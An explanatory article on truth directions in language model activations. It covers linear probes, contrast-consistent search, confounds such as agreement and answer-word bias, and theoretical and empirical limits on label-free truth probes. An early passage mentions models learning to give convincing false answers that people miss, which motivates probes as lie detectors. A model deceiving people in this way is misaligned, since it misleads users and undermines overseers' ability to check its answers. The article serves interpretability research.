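# Sentiment, affirmation and agreement as confounds of truth directions in language models

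## Truth directions and the features that can be mistaken for truth

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. While processing a sentence, it represents the sentence as long lists of numbers called activations. A truth direction is a direction in the space of these activations along which true statements separate from false ones. Since about 2022, researchers have found that a very simple formula applied to the activations can often tell a true statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" from a false one such as "The city of Paris is in Japan".

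One plausible reason that language models separate true statements from false ones, without being explicitly trained to, is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that registers which kind of text it is processing will therefore predict the next words better. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer toy model in which this pattern alone was enough to produce the separation. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later began to separate true from false.

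Much of the interest in truth directions comes from the hope of a lie detector, but they are also used for measurement. *Social Priors* (2026), for example, fitted one direction on Qwen3-32B, froze it, and used it to measure where fine-tuned versions of the model placed various claims between false and true. Such measurements depend on the direction actually representing truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suspected that methods that fail like this may have found some other feature that happened to correlate with truth in the training data.

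### Activations and probes

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 entries. Researchers usually take the vector at the last token, often the full stop. Each position in such a model receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last can draw on the whole statement. The best layer to use depends on the kind of statement, because Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable in earlier layers for simple facts than for arithmetic.

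An activation is then a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is another list of 4,096 numbers, usually written θ. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives one score, the projection θ·a of the activation a onto the direction. A linear probe turns this score into a probability:

p(a) = σ(θ·a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The constant b sets the threshold, and researchers often drop it after subtracting the average activation from every point. When b is zero, scores of −2, 0 and 2 give probabilities of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88.

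*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes as a way to study what happens inside a network. The probes are deliberately simple because a more flexible classifier can memorise surface patterns in its training examples, and its accuracy may then reflect the classifier more than the model. Belinkov (2021) reviews this problem in *Probing Classifiers*. Even a simple probe can accurately predict a property that the model does not use.

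Accuracy depends on where the threshold is set, so many papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance. A probe with a value of 0 scores every false item above every true one, so it separates them as well as a perfect probe does, and reversing the sign of θ would raise its AUROC to 1.

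### Finding a direction with labels

Given statements that people have marked true or false, the commonest method is logistic regression. It adjusts θ and b step by step until the probe gives the highest possible probability to the correct labels. Difference in means needs no such search. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

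A corrected version, θ = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of Σ, the covariance of the activations within each class. This reduces the weight on directions in which statements with the same label vary a lot. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses all three methods side by side as the minimal standard set.

The direction that best separates true statements from false ones can differ from the truth direction, along which an activation moves when a false statement becomes true. Suppose the topic of a statement has its own direction, which is not orthogonal to the truth direction. Logistic regression will then tilt its probe away from the truth direction, because reducing interference from topic improves classification. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) make the same distinction between a direction that divides two groups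 and a direction that carries a point from one group to the other.

Marks and Tegmark added directions to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B while it judged false statements, and measured how far its answers moved towards "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means false statements were labelled "TRUE" with the same confidence as true ones. When trained on plain city statements, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13, although the two classified about equally well.

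### Finding a direction without labels

Labelling statements as true or false requires someone who knows the answer. A model can pick up human errors from the text it learns from, and if people reward it for convincing answers, it can learn to give false ones that they fail to catch. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore argued for looking for truth in the activations without labels. An alternative is to train on easy questions with known answers and hope that the result carries over to hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compare both approaches in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

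This problem already occurs in practice. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators were right 60% of the time on a task at which pretrained models far outdo people. A label-free method, though not one that uses probes, reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on the correct labels.

Label-free probes are built from contrast pairs, which are two versions of one text that differ only in the answer attached, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two answers is right, but researchers don't have to label which. Burns and colleagues take the activation for each version, normalise it to try to remove the trace of the answer word itself, and propose two methods for using the result.

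The simpler method subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and finds the direction along which the differences vary most across all pairs, which is their top principal component. If the members of a pair differ mainly in truth, this should be a truth direction.

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, trains a linear probe instead. Write p⁺ for the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the probability it gives to the "No" version. The training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

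- consistency loss: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
- confidence loss: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its denial. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input would also make this loss zero, so the confidence loss penalises that output.

If a probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 for the pair about cats, its consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and its confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The undecided probe, which gives 0.5 for both, has a higher total because its consistency loss is 0 but its confidence loss is 0.25. The first probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 and counts as "yes". A probe that gave 0.2 and 0.9 would have the same loss but answer "no". Neither CCS nor the principal component determines which end of the direction is the true one. In their evaluations, Burns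 and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Adding a prefix of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the accuracy of CCS on the same model, which went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

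### What a confound is

"Truth" usually has a narrow meaning in this literature. Marks and Tegmark restrict it to whether a factual statement is true or false, and exclude honesty, correct question answering and compliance with instructions. Work on contrast pairs extends it to whether the answer attached to a question is correct. In both cases the statements are mostly simple and uncontroversial, so even a direction that separates true from false statements well might represent what people commonly believe.

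A confound is a feature that correlates with truth, positively or negatively, in the data used to find a direction, so that the direction partly encodes it. The model's activations must also carry the feature. This problem can affect probes for any property. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examined a sentiment probe and found that the internal feature most informative about its score was almost equally active on positive and negative texts. This feature seems to register the kind of text, so the probe partly encodes that too.

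Four features come up again and again as candidates in the case of truth. Sentiment is whether the content is pleasant or unpleasant. Affirmation is whether the answer is "yes" or "no", whatever the question. Polarity is whether a statement is affirmative or negated, for example with "not". Agreement is whether a text agrees with an opinion, belief or instruction in the prompt. They are easily run together, since a "yes" often agrees with somebody and a "not" often sounds negative, but single sentences pull them apart:

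| Text | Truth | Sentiment | Affirmation | Polarity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | true | neutral | no answer word | affirmative | no opinion given |
| "Paris is not in Germany." | true | neutral | no answer word | negated | no opinion given |
| "Is Paris in Germany? No" | true | neutral | "no" | affirmative question | no opinion given |
| "Is Paris in Germany? Yes" | false | neutral | "yes" | affirmative question | no opinion given |
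| "The Black Death killed millions of people." | true | negative | no answer word | affirmative | no opinion given |
| "Sydney is the capital of Australia", after a user has expressed that belief | false | neutral | no answer word | affirmative | agrees |

Polarity confounds truth directions indirectly. In a dataset with no negated statements, polarity does not vary, so it cannot correlate with anything. But some other feature can correlate with truth in that dataset, and the correlation can reverse in statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest close association as an example. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. *Truth is Universal* accordingly describes a two-dimensional truth subspace, with one general direction and one that flips with polarity.

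Text probability can correlate strongly with truth. For the city statements of Marks and Tegmark, the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85, but the correlation is −0.63 when "not" is added to the statements. A probe that scored well on the plain statements might therefore be detecting plausibility. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training probes on nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated, so the truth probes cannot have been detecting only plausibility.

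High accuracy against a baseline of 50% is weak evidence of a truth direction. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a study of how models handle competing instructions, the best probe reached 97% accuracy, but surface features of the prompts explained 80 of those 97 points.

### Two features in two dimensions

As a simple example, suppose a model's activations have only two entries. The first is +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. The second is +3 if the text agrees with an opinion in the prompt and −3 if it disagrees. A true text that disagrees therefore has the activation (1, −3). In the training data, half the texts are true, half agree with the opinion, and the correlation between truth and agreement is 0.5, so the two entries have the same sign for three out of four texts.

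The true texts then average (1, 1.5), because 3 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 1.5, and the false ones average (−1, −1.5). The difference in means is (2, 3), so the supposed truth direction puts more weight on agreement than on truth.

Projecting the four kinds of text onto it gives these scores: 11 for true and agreeing, 7 for false and agreeing, −7 for true and disagreeing, −11 for false and disagreeing. With the threshold at zero, the probe sorts purely by agreement. How good it looks depends on the data somebody tests it on:

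| Correlation in the test data | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as in training | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |

When truth and agreement are uncorrelated, accuracy drops to chance. The AUROC is still 0.75, because true texts rank above false ones both among texts that agree and among texts that disagree. At a correlation of −1, every true text scores −7 and every false one scores 7, so the probe misclassifies every text.

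Inversions like this occur in real models. A probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions in layers 4 to 10. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect by building three datasets in which truth is anti-correlated with a suspected confound. Each of the eight earlier probes they tried failed on at least one dataset.

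The covariance correction helps in the example. If we add random noise with variance 1 to both entries, the first entry has variance 1 within each class and the second has variance 7.75. Dividing the difference in means, (2, 3), by these variances gives roughly (2, 0.39). The average score of each kind of text now has the right sign, whatever the correlation in the test data. This works only because truth and agreement don't match in a quarter of the training texts. If their correlation in training had been 1, the difference in means would have been (2, 6), both variances would have been 1, and the correction would have changed nothing. When two labels always agree in training, no fitting procedure can determine which one the probe measures, as Jayabahu (2026) argues in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

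Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use a correlated feature even when the target feature, here truth, separates the data perfectly by itself. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the dividing line and the nearest items. Logistic regression on separable data tends towards such a classifier. If the correlated feature matches the label on those nearest items, giving it a little weight moves them further from the line. This widens the margin, so training favours a probe that uses both features.

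### Correlation with labels, or variance

If truth and agreement are instead uncorrelated in the training data, the true texts average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). The difference in means is (2, 0), a pure truth direction. Agreement is still three times as strong as truth, but it cancels in the averages.

The same change makes a label-free method worse. If the two members of every contrast pair differ in both truth and agreement, as they do when the prompt contains an opinion and the answers are "yes" and "no", the pair differences are (±2, ±6), with variance 4 along truth and 36 along agreement. The top principal component is then (0, 1), which lies entirely along agreement. With the old correlation of 0.5, it would have been about (0.18, 0.98), which has a small truth component.

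CCS behaves much like the principal component, in spite of its appeal to logic. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show why. Let X and Y be the projections of a pair's two members onto some direction, after normalisation has set both averages to zero. The variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The squared terms are large when the projections lie far from zero, which the confidence loss rewards. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which the consistency loss rewards. A direction with high variance in the pair differences therefore tends to have a low CCS loss.

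Experiments suggest that CCS gets most of its accuracy from the confidence loss. When Schouten and Bloem trained probes on city statements in Llama-2-7b, full CCS was 99% accurate, the confidence loss alone 98%, and the consistency loss alone 70%. They also found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards the top principal components. Burns and colleagues reported 70.1% accuracy for the plain principal component and 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, concluded that label-free methods find the most prominent feature in the activations, meaning the one that accounts for the most variation.

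A labelled method finds the feature that correlates with the labels, while a label-free method finds the feature that varies most. Breaking the correlation between truth and agreement in the training data therefore corrects the difference-in-means direction, but not the directions found by CCS or the principal component. Correcting those requires removing the variance due to agreement or making it smaller than the variance due to truth.

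## Why consistency under negation does not single out truth

The case for CCS rests on negation consistency, the requirement that the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to one. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model are likely to behave like this. Laid out as premises, their argument is:

1. A model's representation of truth obeys negation consistency.
2. Few other features in the model do.
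3. A direction that gives consistent and confident probabilities is therefore probably a truth direction.

The argument for using consistency under negation to find truth depends mostly on the claim that few other features are consistent in this way. The claim allows some exceptions, such as a feature for what people believe. Burns hoped there would be only a handful, so that a little extra information would be enough to identify the right one.

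### Any yes-or-no property can have zero loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that, as far as the CCS loss is concerned, truth is no better than any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Their Theorem 1 starts from an arbitrary function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q, and builds a probe from it:

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The proof only requires putting these values into the two losses:

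- consistency loss: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
- confidence loss: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

Since p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ both equal h(q), the probe's final answer is h(q) too.

Suppose h is 1 when a question mentions an animal. For "Are cats reptiles?" the probe then gives a probability of 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No". These probabilities are perfectly consistent and confident, but the answer is wrong. With n questions there are 2ⁿ possible functions h, all with a loss of zero, and only one gives the correct answer to every question.

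Theorem 2 covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1 because σ only approaches those values. Given any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe with the same loss that gives those answers. The new probe keeps the original probabilities for questions where the original probe already gives the wanted answer. For all other questions, it replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. For example, a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and its consistency loss stays at 0.01.

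The original confidence loss changes from 0.04 to 0.01 because it favours low probabilities over high ones for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a symmetric version, which squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and gives 0.01 both before and after. The argument doesn't depend on this correction, because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ reverses the answer without changing the original loss.

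As Farquhar and colleagues point out, neither theorem shows that CCS will learn such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. Burns and colleagues were discussing features in a language model, and a model need not encode an arbitrary h. But the theorems do show that consistency under negation is not enough to single out truth, so whether CCS finds truth depends on which consistent features a model encodes, and how strongly.

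### Why the answer word matters

A linear probe cannot get a low loss from a property of the question alone. To see why, give h the values +1 and −1, with half the questions having each, and let w be +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". Suppose an activation's projection onto some direction is

θ·a = αh + βw + γhw

Here α, β and γ are the contributions of the property, the answer word and their product, respectively. The average is β over the "Yes" texts and −β over the "No" texts. Normalisation subtracts these averages and leaves (α + γ)h for the "Yes" member of a pair and (α − γ)h for the "No" member.

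If γ is zero, the two members of the pair have the same score, so the probe gives them the same probability p. The average of p and 1 − p is always 0.5, which favors neither answer. The loss for the pair is (2p − 1)² + p², which has a minimum of 0.2 at p = 0.4.

If instead α is zero and γ is not, the scores are γh and −γh. With b at zero, the two probabilities add up to one, and a longer θ pushes them as close to 0 and 1 as desired. The probe's answer to every question is then h. So a linear probe can exploit a property of the question only if the model also encodes the product hw, which indicates whether the property and the answer word match.

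This product is an interaction feature. In logic it corresponds to an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Suppose, for example, that each prompt ends with a random word after the answer:

| End of the prompt | Random word (h) | Answer word (w) | Interaction (hw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "negative. Banana" | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| "positive. Shed" | −1 | +1 | −1 |
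| "negative. Shed" | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The interaction averages zero among the "positive" texts and among the "negative" ones, so subtracting the average for each answer word leaves it unchanged.

Truth has the same form. If h is the correct answer to the question, hw is +1 exactly when the attached answer is right. A normalisation that removed every interaction with the answer word would therefore also remove truth.

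### The random-word experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested this case with the language model Chinchilla-70B on IMDb, a collection of film reviews. The standard prompt shows a review and ends by calling its sentiment "positive" or "negative", and the two versions form a contrast pair. For the modified prompts, they added "Banana" to both members of a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both members of the rest. They trained each probe with 50 random seeds.

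With the standard prompts, CCS, the top principal component and k-means (a method that sorts points into clusters) all classified the reviews well. With the modified prompts, their accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance (50%). The principal component and k-means instead identified the added word with high accuracy. CCS's results depended on its starting point, which the random seed sets, and with a substantial number of seeds it identified the word 100% of the time.

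The activations still encoded the review's sentiment. Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, and a plot of the activations showed groups for both the added word and the review's sentiment. The groups for the word were more clearly separated, and the label-free methods found this more prominent feature instead of the sentiment.

Results on other data fit this reading, since the outcome depended on which feature was prominent. In Chinchilla, on DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a text, the correct choice varied more than the random word. The principal component and k-means mostly found the correct choice, while CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the random word. The random words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, which was further trained to follow instructions, although some CCS probes still learned them.

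### Do models encode such interactions?

Samuel Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, doubted that these results were possible because they require a model to encode whether "Banana" goes with "positive", which seems useless. Rohin Shah, who worked on the random-word study, replied that models do encode exclusive ors of this kind. One possible reason is that if a model encodes two features and their exclusive or, later layers can compute any logical combination of the two with a linear operation.

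In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) set out to prove Shah wrong but concluded that Shah was right. He took statements about cities and their negations, put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and trained linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. The probes classified every exclusive or he tried with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, including whether the text contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", which the model has no obvious use for.

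He also subtracted the average separately for negated and plain statements, much as CCS does for answer words. Afterward, a linear probe could no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the exclusive or of "not" and "Alice". He got the same result in another version that used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

The baseline for these probes should be 75% rather than 50%, because a probe that detects "Alice", "not" or both agrees with the exclusive or in three of the four combinations and needs no interaction feature. As a control, Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys what the model has learned. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but did no better than 75% on the exclusive or. The interaction therefore seems to come from something the model learned, not just from the large number of dimensions.

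Readers raised several doubts. One tried a similar test on a different model, combining "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes were over 90% accurate on each feature separately but at most 75% accurate on the exclusive or, which is the accuracy a probe for plain "or" would get. The reader called this result preliminary. Another asked why some of the control probes were less than 50% accurate. Marks attributed this to the small dataset, because if statements about India happen to be mostly true in the training set, they must be mostly false in the test set. He reran the "banana" version with 10,000 texts to avoid the problem.

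There is also a mathematical limit on how many combinations of features a model can encode. With three features, a model could encode the exclusive or of all three as well as of each pair, and the number of combinations doubles with every feature added. A reader proved that a linear probe can read all the exclusive ors of n features perfectly only if the activations have at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions in each activation, so it could do this for at most 24 features. Models therefore cannot encode every combination, but the random-word result requires only the exclusive ors of pairs.

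The interactions must also be weaker than the features they combine. In statements that start with "Alice:", truth and the exclusive or of truth and "Alice" carry the same information. If both were equally strong, a truth probe trained only on these statements would rely on both features equally, and on statements starting with "Bob:" their contributions would cancel, leaving accuracy at 50%. Marks found that such a probe transferred well. In his data, "not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third principal components, while their exclusive or appeared only from about the sixth.

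CCS can still pick out a weak interaction between the question and the answer word, because normalisation and pairing remove the alternatives. Normalisation removes the answer word itself, and anything that depends only on the question is the same in both members of a pair. This leaves only interactions between the two, and truth is only one of them.

Marks also concluded that small models in the original experiments could score well on film reviews without a general representation of truth. They could do so by combining many features that each match a word in the review with a word in the answer. For example, a feature that records whether a review contains "great" and the answer is "positive" would be a good guide to the right answer.

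### How much the consistency loss contributes

If consistency singled out truth, CCS should clearly outperform methods that do not require it. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* (Emmons, 2023) compared the results that Burns and colleagues published for their different methods. The top principal component of the pair differences reached 97% of CCS's accuracy. A version of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction that separates the differences into two distinct groups, reached 98% of CCS's accuracy.

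Even the remaining gap may be unrelated to consistency, because CCS learns the constant b and can therefore move its threshold, while the other two methods keep theirs at zero. Emmons suggested testing this by comparing AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. On this view, the methods work because the contrast pairs cancel most of what varies between questions, which makes the relevant direction easy to find.

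The principal component also depends partly on consistency, since it favours opposite scores within a pair. But this gives no advantage to truth, because every interaction with the answer word produces opposite scores. Schouten and Bloem rewrite CCS as an eigenproblem, the kind of calculation that also yields principal components, and obtain similar performance from an exact solution without step-by-step training.

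Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers that CCS and the principal component gave to each question. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 when both are right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 when both are wrong). In every case they examined, the actual agreement was higher than this calculation predicts. That alone is fairly weak evidence that the methods find the same feature, because any two methods tend to fail on the same hard questions. The evidence is more convincing when combined with the random-word results, where both methods detected "Banana" and "Shed".

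### Many accurate probes

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. He ran it repeatedly on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, two of the models that Burns and colleagues had used, and required each new direction to be orthogonal to all earlier ones. Over 20 rounds, average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate across all datasets and the second was 91% accurate.

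The 20 accurate directions need not be 20 different features, so they are weaker evidence than they seem against the hope that only a handful of directions would need checking. Orthogonal directions can separate the same points. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, yet both separate two points that differ only in their first entry. Similarly, 20 orthogonal directions can each have a cosine similarity of about 0.22 with a single truth direction. Burns replied that if the probes sort texts into true and false in roughly the same way, they are equivalent for his purposes.

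Roger also removed the difference in means between true and false texts from the activations. The accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes then dropped to about 50%, and he concluded that one direction contains all the linearly readable information about truth. This doesn't establish how many features there are, because removing that difference makes the averages of the two classes equal. A linear probe then has no signal to use, however many features contributed to the difference.

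His results on new questions are more damaging to the original argument. The CCS loss on these questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than the loss from giving every text a probability of 0.4. The probes often rated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false. They still got most questions right because they tended to give the correct answer a higher probability. So consistency is not necessary for accuracy, and Theorem 1 shows that it is not sufficient either.

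Roger attributed the high loss to overfitting. When activations have more entries than there are training texts, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of those texts, so even a meaningless h may reach a low training loss. Burns did not think the distinction between training and test data was essential, because a method that needs no labels can be trained directly on the questions of interest.

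Roger found that even probes with random weights were about 75% accurate on some easy datasets, partly because the evaluation reverses any probe that scores below 50%. Burns answered that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% still cuts errors to a fifth. He also took the success of random probes as a sign that truth is prominent in these models.

### Ordinary prompts and natural distractors

CCS did work on the prompts it was designed for. In the original tests it raised T5's accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5%, although RoBERTa's fell from 64.3% to 62.1%. Its accuracy also varied less across prompt wordings than that of the models' own calibrated answers, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1. Roger confirmed that a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each, so CCS had evidently found something that the tasks share. When no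 other feature interacts strongly with the answer word, truth may well be what varies most.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a real dataset is unlikely to have "Banana" at the end of half its texts. They found the same failure with a more realistic distraction, a prompt that stated the opinion of a character called Alice. They also tested the method without adding a rival feature, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Telling Chinchilla to interpret the questions literally made the label-free probes more accurate, but a researcher without labels could not have known which prompt gave more accurate probes.

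Canavan and colleagues looked for naturally occurring rival features. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on political statements with two independent labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, the predictions of every method except combinations of many principal components matched political leaning better. Prompting and probes trained on easy labelled questions failed in the same way, so the consistency loss is not the only cause.

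In the same study, some irrelevant features had little effect. When the researchers added extra punctuation to some solutions of maths problems, most methods stayed within five percentage points of their usual accuracy. Changing the tense changed accuracy by less than two points for most methods. An irrelevant feature has to be prominent for a method to find it instead of truth, and the extra punctuation was not prominent enough.

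One could require more than consistency under negation, such as probabilities that also behave correctly when statements are joined by "and". Farquhar and colleagues expect that this would rule out distractors like "Banana" but not the beliefs of other people. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous individuals believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of these features could satisfy the same logical rules as truth. For example, someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia also thinks that "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" is false. How many such features models contain is an open question.

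## "Yes" and "no": the answer word

The two texts in a contrast pair always end in different answer words, so a direction found from such pairs may encode only whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No". Such an affirmation feature would differ from a model's tendency to answer "yes", which concerns the model's output, and from assent to a proposition, which a model can express with "yes", "no" or neither.

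When someone answers a negative question, "yes" or "no" alone may not show whether they agree. An English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "Yes" or "No" and mean the same thing. In Japanese, answering a neutral negative question like this with *hai* ("yes") confirms that the speaker does not agree. German has a separate word, *doch*, for contradicting a negative.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages to questions about short moral stories. Many of the replies were interpreted in two ways. A fixed rule took an opening "yes" as affirming the term named in the question, while a separate model judged what the whole sentence asserted. The two methods gave different results for 3.3% of replies to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and for 31.3% of replies to negative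 ones such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?". When more careful judges rechecked a sample of the conflicts after negative questions, they agreed with the whole-sentence interpretation in 93–96% of cases.

A contrast pair built on a negative question has no settled label, because whether "yes" or "no" is the right answer depends on a convention. The convention varies even within English. The models' answer words followed the fixed rule 99% of the time after "Don't you think?", but only 22% of the time after "Do you not agree?" and "Do you not oppose?"

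### The tendency to answer "yes" or "no"

People tend to say "yes" to questions whatever the facts. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in 16 open-weight models from four families. They used about 4,000 simple questions, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?", with "yes" the right answer to half of them, and defined

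bias = (number of "yes" answers − number of "no" answers) / number of questions

A model that answers "yes" to 60% of the questions has a bias of 0.2. Most models were biased, but the direction of the bias changed with the questions and the prompt. Given only the question, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on questions about the properties of things, and three leaned towards "no" on questions about short described situations. Adding an instruction and two examples reversed the bias for some families. Models trained to follow instructions were less biased than their base versions, by 0.04 to 0.17 on average.

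Later studies mostly found a lean towards "no". Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found a moderate one in 12 newer models. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, replaced the options A and B with "yes" and "no" in English questions, and the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203% across five models. Huang and colleagues found the same lean for plain questions in all 48 combinations of model and language. It averaged −0.11 on their scale, so models were 22 percentage points less likely to endorse a judgment when the question named it than when the question named its opposite. However, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong biases in both directions among current models.

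Some of this lean may come from the order of the options. If a prompt always prints "yes" before "no", a preference for "no" looks the same as a preference for the second option. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the two effects by printing the options in both orders, for questions about approving and about opposing the same action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91, where −1 is a complete pull towards "no". The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21.

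Huang also replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no pull towards either word (−0.03), but a pull of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Comparing "yes" with "no" would have missed this bias in assent. These pulls were all strongest on moral dilemmas where the model was close to undecided, so they are probably weaker on factual questions that a model finds easy.

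### Correcting the bias

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) tried two corrections. One subtracts the log probabilities that the model gives "yes" and "no" without a question from those it gives after a question. This worked badly, overcorrecting in three of four settings. In one of these, it left a bias in the opposite direction that was slightly larger than the original.

The other correction averages the log probabilities over a sample of questions from the same dataset, and computes

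c = ½ (mean log p("yes") − mean log p("no"))

Moving the two log probabilities towards each other by c makes their averages equal. This brought the average bias close to zero in every setting and raised accuracy by 1% to 7%.

The gains can be much larger when the bias is strong. On a reading comprehension task in the 2026 study, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to 91% of the questions and was 59% accurate. Subtracting the mean log probability of each answer raised its accuracy to about 88%. A sample of 100 questions was generally enough to estimate these means. However, the correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 22% of transfers to another dataset and 10% of transfers to another model or prompt format. The bias therefore depends on the combination of model, questions and prompt.

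Burns and colleagues corrected the models' own answers in a similar way before comparing them with CCS. They moved the threshold until half the predictions were "yes", which raised average accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. The correction needs no labels, but it assumes that "yes" is the right answer half the time.

A model's bias towards "yes" or "no" need not affect a contrast pair, because the researcher writes both answers and each question appears once with each word. The bias matters more when the training texts are answers the model chose. Suppose "yes" is right for 50 of 100 questions, but the model answers "yes" to only 30 of them and is right each time. Of its 70 "no" answers, 50 (71%) are right. Because the "yes" answers are correct more often, a probe trained to recognise correct answers would benefit from detecting the word.

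### What normalisation removes

Normalisation does for activations what the second correction does for log probabilities: it subtracts the average for each answer word.

Without this step, the two halves of each pair are likely to differ more in the answer word than in truth. The last token is often the answer word, and a model starts processing that token from the same vector whatever the question is. The word also differs in the same way in every pair, whereas the model has to compute whether the answer is true and sometimes lacks the information to do so.

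We can write the activations for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question as

x⁺ = q + a + s·t

x⁻ = q − a − s·t

Here q is everything the two texts share, a is the contribution of the answer word (earlier, a stood for a whole activation), and t is the contribution of truth. The sign s is +1 if "yes" is correct and −1 if "no" is correct. The correct text therefore always contains +t. For example, if the answer is "no", then s = −1 and the "No" text contains −s·t = +t.

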